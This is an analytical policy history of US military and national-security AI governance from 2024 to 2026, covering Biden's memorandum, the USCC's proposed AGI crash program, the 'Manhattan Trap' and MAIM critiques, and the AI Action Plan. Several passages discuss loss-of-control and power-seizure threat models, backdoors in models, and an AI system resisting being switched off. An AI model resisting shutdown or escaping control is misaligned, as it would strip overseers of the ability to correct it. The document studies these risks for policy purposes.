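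Securing model weights serves both competition with China and AI safety, because the same measures keep out Beijing and terrorists. The argument that a lead gives developers time to be careful also depends on good security, because a lead gives them very little time if China can copy their models. But Biden only offered the companies help and didn't require them to guard their weights to any particular standard.

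### The framework and its waivers

A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), sets the rules for agencies and lists nine forbidden uses of AI. For instance, agencies may not use AI to track people solely because they exercised a constitutional right, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. Some bans are conditional. Agencies may use AI to estimate civilian deaths from a strike only if the system has passed rigorous testing and trained staff oversee it.

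The nuclear rule forbids removing a human "in the loop" from actions "critical to informing and executing" a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because it covers "informing" the decision, the rule is broader than a ban on automated launch. It seems to rule out a warning system that alerts the President to an incoming attack before a person has checked the data.

A longer list covers high-impact uses, which are legal but need precautions. They include labeling someone a suspected terrorist, tracking people in real time by face or fingerprint for military action, and releasing malicious software that can rewrite itself or spread without human oversight. Agencies had to follow 12 minimum practices for each of these systems, including a written risk assessment, realistic tests and operator training. They were not supposed to use a system unless its benefits meaningfully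 outweighed the remaining risks. The NSCAI had never set such a rule. Autonomous weapons stayed under the Pentagon's separate directive.

SpaceDaily reported that more than a dozen civil liberties groups wrote to Sullivan and other officials in July 2024, complaining that the public knew little about the AI that intelligence and homeland security agencies were using and asking for robust safeguards. When the framework came out, the American Civil Liberties Union objected that it left the agencies to police themselves.

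The waivers are the best evidence for that objection. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the 12 practices for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following the practice would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Almost any delay to an important program could fit those words. The same officer was responsible for removing barriers to AI use, and so had a reason to grant waivers.

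Waivers were subject to some checks. The officer couldn't delegate the decision and had to report each waiver to the White House within three days. Agencies couldn't waive any of the nine bans, and they had to publish yearly totals of waivers. These totals would have shown the public how often agencies used waivers, but not why.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) called the memorandum progress but said the government had to move from voluntary commitments to compulsory ones. That change matters more to the risk of AI catastrophe than the waivers do, because the framework covers only the government's own use of AI and would not apply to a company's dangerous new model before an agency bought it.

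### The one risk Biden and Xi agreed on

Three weeks after the memorandum, Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never said this before. China's official summary of the meeting echoed the statement, according to Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* (2024).

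The Lima statement shows that rivals can agree on a risk from AI while competing hard in it. It came a year after the two leaders decided in San Francisco to start talks on AI, with one official session in Geneva in between. But this was close to the easiest case for agreement. Neither leader gains from a machine that can start a nuclear war without him, and the United States gave up nothing it wanted, since the framework already had a stricter rule. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning and targeting systems that inform it. An agreement to slow the training of frontier models would require both countries to give up something they want, so the Lima statement is little evidence of whether they could reach one.

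Later events fit this cautious reading. In 2025 a United Nations committee voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control over nuclear weapons systems that use AI. The United States voted against it. China apparently abstained, since it was not among the nine opponents and Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, found that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. The vote doesn't prove that either government had changed its mind about Lima, because nuclear powers generally dislike other countries writing rules for their arsenals.

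Trump has since gone somewhat further with Xi. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November, after the two leaders met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said American labs must keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

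### Revocation and replacement

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which ended the developers' duty to report their safety tests. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which led to the AI Action Plan. It ordered a review of everything done under the revoked order and told officials to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the new order more broadly, as an instruction to terminate all of Biden's measures regulating advanced models. The review covered the memorandum, but Trump didn't formally withdraw it for another 16 months.

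On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", including the framework. In it, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" and for making the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. A fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), added that Biden's version had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates", probably meaning its rules on bias and discrimination.

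The claim that rules slow adoption is the reverse of Sullivan's claim that they speed it up, and the evidence for it is thin. Neither document names a system that the rules delayed. The 12 practices weren't due to start until April 2025, when Trump was already in office. In May 2026, when the framework had not yet been rescinded, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks. Biden had also told procurement officials to make room for more suppliers. The paperwork could well have slowed an agency with few AI specialists, but nobody seems to have measured either that effect or the one Sullivan claimed.

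Opinions differ on how much Trump's new memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called it a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on military AI under Biden, described "more continuity than change." Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI center, told Breaking Defense much the same. The memorandum does require agencies' AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it orders common testing methods within 120 days.

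The new memorandum draws on the 2024 one mostly for how agencies should treat the AI they buy, and drops much of the rest. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) pointed out that the new memorandum has no list of forbidden or high-impact uses. Its public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and international rules are no longer an objective. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy and a classified annex, either of which could restore some of the old limits.

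The government also still tests commercial models before release. Biden gave the main job to a civilian institute, which has since become CAISI. Under Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, Klare reports, the National Security Agency now decides which models are powerful enough for government review. Submitting them is still voluntary.

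## The US-China Commission's proposal for an AGI project, 2024

On November 19, 2024, less than four weeks after Biden signed his memorandum, the USCC gave Congress very different advice. Its first recommendation was that lawmakers create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win a race to AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. In 2021 the NSCAI had thought AGI was decades away. Before the USCC's recommendation, no official US body seems to have proposed that the government try to get AGI first.

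### The commission and its members

The USCC dates from October 2000, when President Bill Clinton signed a law giving China permanent normal trade relations. Many members of Congress doubted the deal and wanted a body to monitor its effects on national security. The commissioners still write from that standpoint. In the 2024 report they also proposed, for the first time, revoking China's trade status (China Daily, 2024).

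The party leaders in the House and Senate choose the USCC's 12 commissioners, three each. In 2024 the members included Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton scholar of US-China rivalry, Randall Schriver, a former Pentagon official for Asia, and Michael Kuiken, a former Senate aide on national security. Others knew about textiles, trade law or the Chinese economy. Jacob Helberg was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the armed forces. None of the 12 was an AI researcher, whereas the worry about the NSCAI had been that too many of its commissioners built AI for a living.

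The commissioners held six public hearings that year, heard 59 witnesses and traveled to Taiwan and Japan. Only one hearing was about emerging technology, and it covered quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries as well as AI. The AGI project came first on a list of ten priorities, just above proposals to end duty-free treatment for packages worth less than $800 and to remove tax breaks for investors in blacklisted Chinese companies.

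### Contracts, money and the DX rating

The recommendation is only a few sentences long, but it contains two different standards for AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) describes AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that matched a competent professional at everything would meet the first standard, but only something close to superintelligence would meet the second. A contractor could therefore claim success under the first standard years before anyone met the second.

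One of the commissioners' two specific requests to Congress was for "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for AI, cloud and data-center companies. Congress normally provides money a year at a time, which makes it hard for an agency to promise a company purchases several years ahead. With a multiyear contract, the company can build a data center or order chips knowing that the government will pay. The commissioners named no sum, and Tong noted in the Reuters article *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that they gave no specific investment strategies.

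The commission also wanted the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". This is the top rating in the system the Pentagon uses to get its orders filled first. Most military orders carry the lower rating, DO. A company that receives an order with either rating generally has to accept it, fill it ahead of its ordinary business, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. DX orders take priority over DO orders when the two conflict. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few programs. In 2007, for example, it gave the rating to armored trucks that protected soldiers in Iraq from roadside bombs.

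A DX rating changes which orders suppliers must fill first, but it provides no money and adds no production capacity. If the AGI project ordered 50,000 chips from Nvidia, the company would have to fill that order before a cloud provider's, and makers of transformers and turbines would have to give the project's data centers the same priority. The rating would not bind TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's advanced chips, because it is outside US jurisdiction. The proposal's wording is also odd, because the Pentagon normally rates the orders of a particular program. If it gave the top rating to everything AI needs, AI companies' orders would take priority over orders for most weapons, but not over one another.

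The priority system rests on the Defense Production Act, the same law Biden used in 2023 to make AI developers report their safety tests. The commissioners could have combined the two uses by asking for safety conditions in the project's contracts, but they didn't. A government that pays for a system can require the company to pass a safety test before starting the next, larger training run, or to guard its model weights to a set standard. Biden couldn't order companies to hand over their models, but a large customer can refuse to buy models it hasn't seen. An AGI project could therefore have given the government more power over safety than anything in the 2024 memorandum.

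### The evidence that China is racing

Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Support for this claim would belong in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's chapter on technology, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which has nearly 30 pages on AI but mentions AGI only in the recommendation. The commissioners cited no Chinese AGI program, budget or order from the leadership.

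The evidence did show that China wants to lead in AI. In 2017 its government set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI theory and technology by 2030. It had put more than $150 billion into the chip industry since 2014, and in 2024 it launched an "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy. The share of the world's best AI researchers who worked in China rose from under 3 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2022. All of this is as compatible with ordinary industrial policy as with a secret race to AGI, though "AI+" sounds much more like industrial policy.

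The commissioners' findings suggested that the United States was ahead. They cited estimates that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors and a year or two behind in AI models. Three American companies had 67 percent of the world cloud market, while China's three largest had about 8 percent. The commissioners also thought that censorship was holding Chinese developers back. The Chinese government required companies to pass a security review and to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers were "safe", which to a large extent meant politically acceptable. These requirements do not fit well with the idea that China will do anything to get AGI first.

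The February 2024 hearing, which Helberg co-chaired, seems to have focused on similar topics. CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, written testimony from a Georgetown University research center, covers Chinese investment in AI, the institutions behind its commercial development, and how Beijing governs it. In the chapter's AI section, the commissioners drew on testimony from the hearing mainly when discussing the danger that China would use AI to spread propaganda online.

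The commissioners did not discuss alignment or loss of control in the report's pages on AI. They came closest to safety in a text box on diplomacy, where they noted that China had joined Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, backed a US-led resolution on AI at the United Nations, and met US officials in Geneva in May 2024. They called this "surface-level engagement" because China had refused to limit its military uses of AI. They also complained that Beijing had not publicly answered a US call to commit to human control of nuclear weapons. Xi affirmed that principle with Biden in Lima three days before the report came out, but the commissioners had stopped updating the text on October 11.

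The commission did write about accidents with military AI. It noted that experts in both countries feared that AI could push commanders into hasty decisions in a crisis, and that an enemy could corrupt the data a system learns from. But it presented these fears as reasons China's leaders might hesitate to rely on AI, and didn't ask whether a US crash program would run into the same problems.

### How the commissioners defended it

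According to Tong, Helberg made the historical argument to Reuters that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This argument is fair but limited, because a country can be first to exploit a technology without being first to invent it, by spreading other people's inventions through its economy and armed forces.

Kuiken and Schriver defended the proposal more fully to Axios in early 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. Kuiken had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time. He said the United States shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report "suddenly, one day" that China was further ahead than anyone had thought.

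Kuiken's argument is better than Helberg's because it doesn't depend on evidence that China is racing. If the loss would be very large and the warning might come too late, it can make sense to act before there is proof. The same reasoning applies to loss of control, but Kuiken wanted to act early only on competition with China and left loss of control to be dealt with "along the way".

Axios asked about the fear that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government have AGI than the Chinese government, and that he would take American democracy "any day of the week". This doesn't answer the question, because it assumes that some government will be in control. Kuiken added that there were "definitely risks" and that "we're gonna have to confront those issues". Schriver, asked about regulation, said he didn't think the Trump administration was "completely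 allergic" to it. He was more worried that the country would be complacent "as China surged ahead".

### Is the evidence too thin?

The journalist Garrison Lovely attacked the proposal on the day it came out. He pointed out that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always while recommending that the United States race to build it. He argued that if the commissioners had good evidence that China was racing, they would surely have included some, though he didn't claim to know that it wasn't.

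Lovely also found mistakes that suggested nobody with much knowledge of AI had read the draft. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". Lovely compared the report to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union actually had far fewer, but the warnings had already helped to justify a large buildup.

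The mistakes matter less than they seem to, because someone can confuse product names and still be right that AGI would transform the balance of power. The commissioners also had classified briefings, so they may have known things they couldn't publish. However, Kuiken's advice not to rely on the intelligence agencies makes it less likely that he had seen decisive evidence in them. Public plans from 2017 are also weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted by late 2024.

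The missing evidence is harder to excuse because the proposal could do harm if China had other plans. Chinese officials read these reports, and China Daily covered the AGI proposal within days. A Chinese planner unsure of American intentions now had a unanimous, bipartisan recommendation to go by. If Beijing wasn't racing to build AGI in November 2024, the proposal gave it a reason to start. The commissioners should at least have weighed that risk.

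### The Manhattan trap

A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) made a more ambitious objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. They granted everything the advocates of a race believe about AI and China, but argued that a race would still be a mistake. The paper is about superintelligence, which they define as a system that vastly exceeds people at almost every mental task.

"The Manhattan Trap" argues that a race makes sense only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and if governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. The advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence arrived as a sudden jump, since rivals could match gradual progress. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by finding an enemy's hidden missiles. Otherwise the loser could still threaten to destroy the winner's cities.

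Katzke and Futerman thought that a country in such a race would have to get past three dangers:

- **War.** If an American superintelligence would leave China defenseless, China has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. The United States could avoid this if China didn't realize what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could keep the project secret, but the electricity, construction and chip purchases would probably give it away. Or China could hold back because it expected to win, but that means the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety.
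- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat the world's armies would be the worst possible system to lose control of. The sudden jump that makes the advantage decisive would also leave developers almost no time to adapt their safety methods. Rivalry would then push money and staff from safety work into speed.
- **Concentration of power.** A system that could overpower China could also overpower everyone else in the United States. Whoever ran it, whether a company, a project leader or a group of officials, could stage a coup with a good chance of success. A race would make this more likely by requiring speed and secrecy.

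The last danger is a direct objection to Kuiken's argument. He wanted the United States to control AGI because it is a democracy, but on these assumptions the country might not remain one.

Katzke and Futerman accept that racing can be rational for a country acting alone. In one of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building then carries a 10 percent risk of disaster and waiting a 20 percent risk, so a government that cares only about its own survival will build. The way out is an agreement that makes China less likely to build one.

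Whether an agreement could hold depends on what each side would gain by breaking it. Katzke and Futerman described a "trust dilemma", the same structure as the assurance game that applied to the NSCAI's nuclear pledge. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (These are the values that fit their description. The printed table has the last two the other way around, if one reads it in the usual order.)

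Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. That is why Katzke and Futerman thought inspections could be "far from perfect" and still work.

But this result depends heavily on valuing winning alone at 2. If a country thinks winning alone is worth 9, it needs to be more than 50 percent confident in its rival before it holds back. If it thinks winning alone is worth more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence is enough. Kuiken and Helberg presumably think an American victory would be worth a great deal. Katzke and Futerman gave good reasons to expect less. Those reasons are strongest if the three dangers are likely, but Katzke and Futerman took no position on how likely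 loss of control is.

The commissioners could also reply that they proposed AGI, not superintelligence. If AGI arrives gradually, and its benefits depend on how well a country uses it, then all three dangers are smaller. Katzke and Futerman accepted this, and said that a general technological lead over China doesn't require a race to superintelligence. But then the case for a crash program is also weaker, since getting to AGI a few months later would do little harm. The commissioners' definition also makes this reply hard to defend, because they wrote that AGI would surpass the sharpest minds at every task.

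The paper's claim that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI has aged worst. Katzke and Futerman pointed to the project's enormous data centers, which satellites can see. But companies now use data centers of that size to run ordinary commercial products, and several say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence. To tell the two apart, an inspector would need to know what was happening inside the buildings. Katzke and Futerman do acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

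Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) extended the argument in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, using a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

### Would the project invite sabotage?

In March 2025, people much closer to the national security establishment criticized the proposal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rejected it by name in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Eric Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI, which made it hard to accuse him of not caring about China. Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies and the Pentagon.

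"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, describes a project that would send AI chips to a compound in the American desert and use superintelligence to gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. Satellites could easily see the compound, and an enemy could attack it. Many of the best researchers there would be Chinese citizens, which would make spying hard to prevent. The paper argues that China would not stand by and risk being dominated by a United States with superintelligence or destroyed in an American AI accident.

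Hendrycks and his coauthors believed that the threat of sabotage could be useful. Under what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, each great power deters the others from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The name is a play on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack. Sabotage could escalate from spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to strikes on data centers. They thought MAIM already described the situation between the United States and China, and wanted both governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centers far from cities.

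The fear behind this is mostly about AI that does AI research. Their example is a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher, with 10,000 copies running at once. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. They thought a country that did this at full speed would probably lose control, but might try anyway because the resulting lead could last for years or forever. Governments under pressure might accept a risk of disaster of 10 percent or more. By contrast, when Manhattan Project scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

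Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the actual proposal. The commissioners never mentioned a desert compound or a strategic monopoly. Kuiken had in mind contracts with existing companies, which have data centers in many states. Disabling all of them would be much harder for an attacker than disabling one site. However, the DX rating would have steered scarce chips toward the project, as Hendrycks and his coauthors assumed.

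It is also unclear whether China would carry out such an attack. A strike on American soil could start a war between nuclear powers, so the threat is believable only if Chinese leaders are convinced that superintelligence is close and would be decisive. According to the same paper, several private "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. If visible attempts to build superintelligence invited serious sabotage, those companies should have been the first victims. No such attack has come to light, though covert sabotage could go unnoticed. But a government program whose stated purpose was to beat China would look more threatening than a company selling chatbots, even if the two used the same buildings. This seems to be the most useful point in the critique, and it applies to the commission's wording as much as to its plan.

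Katzke and Futerman disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about what to do instead. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and that a treaty without verification or the threat of force would be "toothless". Katzke and Futerman expected states to comply with an agreement mainly because they fear a race. Both arguments rely on large AI projects being hard to hide, which makes inspection possible under Katzke and Futerman's plan and sabotage possible under the other. Both plans could fail if developers learn to train powerful systems in small or scattered data centers.

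### How well the wartime comparison fits

The Manhattan Project kept its existence from the public for three years, but Soviet spies passed on so much that the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy of an American one. An AI project would be harder to hide and possibly easier to steal from, since a thief could copy a finished model's weights onto a few drives. Katzke and Futerman saw a trap here too, because if China can steal the results, the United States pays for both countries' progress, and if China can't, it has more reason to attack. Secrecy would also keep out independent testers who might catch a dangerous fault.

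The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output at its peak. The same share in 2024 would be roughly $117 billion a year. That would have been a huge federal program, but Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company and Meta together spent about three times as much on capital investment in 2025, most of it for data centers. The government built the bomb because no company would have. Since companies are already investing heavily in AI, it isn't clear what federal money would add, except perhaps faster access to power and chips, or work that the market doesn't reward. Safety research is an obvious example, but the commissioners didn't mention it.

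Kuiken told Axios that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program "were all contracts with industry". This is partly true. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government owned the plant, the plutonium and the bombs, and was the only customer. AI companies own their models and sell them to anyone who pays. Contracts alone would give the government a product and some influence. To get the kind of control it had in 1945, it would have to take over some of the most valuable companies in the world, which the commissioners did not propose.

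Unlike an AGI project, the Manhattan Project had a clear end point. By 1942 physicists knew that a chain reaction was possible in principle and what a bomb had to do. When they set one off in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, everyone present could tell that it had worked. There is no such test for AGI, and the commissioners' double definition doesn't provide one. Developers would also have no reason to stop once they reached AGI, because a slightly better system would always be within reach. The race would therefore put pressure on safety for as long as it lasted.

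The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb. Germany had given up on building one quickly by 1942, and in late 1944 American investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing how little progress it had made. The project continued anyway. Starting it was still reasonable given what people knew at the time, and Kuiken would argue much the same about AGI. But the comparison also shows, though the commissioners probably didn't intend it to, that a program can continue after the threat that justified it has gone, so someone should keep checking whether the rival is really competing.

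### What Congress and the White House did

Congress did not create the AGI project, but the defense act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, and how to govern it. In March, With Honor (2026), a group that supports military veterans in Congress, listed proposals for the next year's act. One would add an assessment of China's progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. Another would make the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI. The first would supply the evidence that was missing when the Commission recommended a race in 2024, and it would have been better to collect that evidence beforehand.

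The White House later used the same comparison for a different purpose, applying AI to science. On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directed the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories that grew out of the wartime project, to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform that researchers would use to train AI models for science and automate experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems to work on and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them.

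The Genesis order didn't mention AGI. It aimed to speed up research in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology, and like any other order, it depended on money from Congress. Its security rules were mostly meant to prevent unauthorized access to data and models. Like the Manhattan Project, Genesis uses government laboratories and has concrete technical goals. It is much less risky than a race to AGI because it can succeed without building the most capable system in the world. But a platform that automates research could eventually help automate AI research too, and the order contained no plan for that.

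### The commission's later requests

The USCC soon turned to other priorities. The top recommendation in its November 2025 report was a single agency to run export controls and sanctions. The commission also asked Congress to set a goal of leading the world in quantum computing by 2030. By then, Helberg had become an under secretary of state.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its next report on November 18, 2026. Its chair, Schriver, and vice chair, Kuiken, had defended a crash program in 2025, but the commission now concentrated on what Americans buy from China and sell to it. The report has 30 recommendations, ten of them priorities, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) identified AI, chips and data security as its main concerns. One chapter covers "China's bid to control the AI stack from wafer to weights", meaning everything from the silicon in the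 chips to the finished models. The commissioners asked for security reviews of Chinese open-weight models and for conditions on exports of advanced chips.

These requests fit the commission's expertise better, and they could improve safety somewhat. A security review might find that a Chinese model contains hidden flaws or could help someone make a weapon. Limits on chips slow frontier model development in China without requiring American companies to hurry. But reviewers who examine only Chinese models will miss the same faults in American ones, which the commission has no mandate to review.

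Others in Congress were working on the same problem. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. Two days after the USCC's report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report, which found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best, and that ordinary tests may miss some of their security problems. The report compared the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American phone companies kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove it.

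The House investigators also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If they are right, an American crash program would have advanced China's AI too. A company can learn a good deal from a rival's model by training on its answers, without stealing the weights. The United States could have spent heavily to reach AGI first, then lost its lead within a few months of putting the system to wide use.

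## The AI Action Plan, 2025

The Trump White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. It begins by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI because whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. This race is broader than the race to AGI that the USCC wanted Congress to fund, and the plan aims to win it mainly by removing obstacles for private companies.

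A country's AI ecosystem grows when others build on its chips and models, so it could have the largest ecosystem without reaching AGI first. The AI Action Plan doesn't mention AGI. It compares the contest to the space race but doesn't explain how anyone would know when the contest was over.

### From Order 14179 to the plan

Trump's Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Its only use of the word "safe" is in the title of the Biden order that Trump had revoked. The order gave three officials 180 days to write a plan for achieving the policy.

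The plan's signatories were Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The White House had earlier received about 10,000 public comments, including many from AI companies.

The plan has three pillars, covering innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Most of its steps are ordinary economic policy, such as faster permits for data centers, a stronger power grid, training for electricians and more AI in government offices.

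The AI Action Plan promises in its introduction to prevent misuse and theft of advanced technology and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", but it does not say what those risks might be. Its safety provisions are scattered across all three pillars.

### The safety provisions

| Provision | Lead | Main task | Money or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | The Pentagon's research agency DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | Start a research program | No sum or date |
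| Evaluations ecosystem | The standards institute NIST, CAISI, the Energy Department and others | Write testing guidelines and build places to try out AI systems | No sum, and no date except for meetings at least twice a year |
| American frontier models | CAISI | Test for help with cyberattacks and weapons, in partnership with developers | No sum or date |
| Chinese models | CAISI | Test for censorship, security flaws and hidden malicious behavior | No sum or date |
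| DNA synthesis | The White House science office for data sharing; no lead for the main rule | Make federally funded institutions buy from companies that screen orders | A condition on existing funding, with no date |
| Incident response | NIST, with CAISI | Add AI failures to emergency plans | No sum or date |

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025; copy in AGORA, a database of AI policies) is unusually frank about how little anyone understands AI systems. It says developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behavior hard to predict. It calls for research on interpretability, on control (ways to keep a system within limits) and on robustness against inputs designed to make a system fail. It also proposes a hackathon in which academics would try to break AI systems.

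The AI Action Plan's provision on research into why AI models act as they do is the one that bears most directly on loss of control. Its stated reason is that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defense, a form of the familiar argument that safety speeds adoption. That argument is stronger here than for testing, because a method for explaining a model's behavior could also expose dangers that its users would never see. Still, an agency that funds the work for the armed forces will probably favor research on the failures that bother soldiers today.

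The AI Action Plan called for NIST and CAISI to help agencies test the AI they use. It also called for the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to invest in testbeds, secure settings where researchers can try out new systems under realistic conditions. Regulators were to "explore" using evaluations when they apply existing law, but none of these measures requires companies to test anything.

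The AI Action Plan called for CAISI to test the most capable American models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It argued that because the United States leads, the risks in its models are an early sign of what adversaries will soon have. That is a good reason to test, but it makes the tests mainly a warning to the country's defenders. The plan didn't say what should happen to a model found to be dangerous.

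The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to check whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and whether they contain backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave). CAISI was also to track the spread of foreign models and the state of the competition. Separately, the plan asked intelligence agencies and others to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects. The USCC had recommended a crash program without publishing such evidence, so collecting it was a sensible and cheap improvement.

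**DNA synthesis.** Many laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and checks who the customer is. Screening limits the harm an AI model can do, because a design for a virus is of little use to someone who can't get the DNA. The AI Action Plan calls for requiring every institution with federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen, and for enforcing the rule "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

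Terrorists are unlikely to hold federal grants, so the rule would work indirectly, through DNA suppliers. Suppliers want universities as customers, and a supplier that builds a screening system for them can use it on every order. But suppliers could still sell unscreened DNA to private buyers, and foreign suppliers could ignore the American market. In May 2025 Trump had already ordered the science office to replace Biden's screening rules within 90 days, but the office missed the deadline.

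**Incident response.** If an AI system fails in a way that disrupts a power grid or a hospital, emergency teams should know what to do. The plan called for NIST to work with industry on standards for such teams, and for the government to revise its cybersecurity playbooks so that security officers consult AI specialists. These measures cover accidents fairly well but not a system that resists being switched off, although some of the same preparations would help.

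The parts of the plan that favor speed also mostly lack funding amounts and deadlines. But on the day the plan was published, Trump signed three executive orders, on data center permits, exports of American AI, and political bias in the models that federal agencies buy. None was devoted to a safety provision. The orders gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the export program and the White House budget office 120 days to write the rules on bias.

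### Rules, states and the NIST framework

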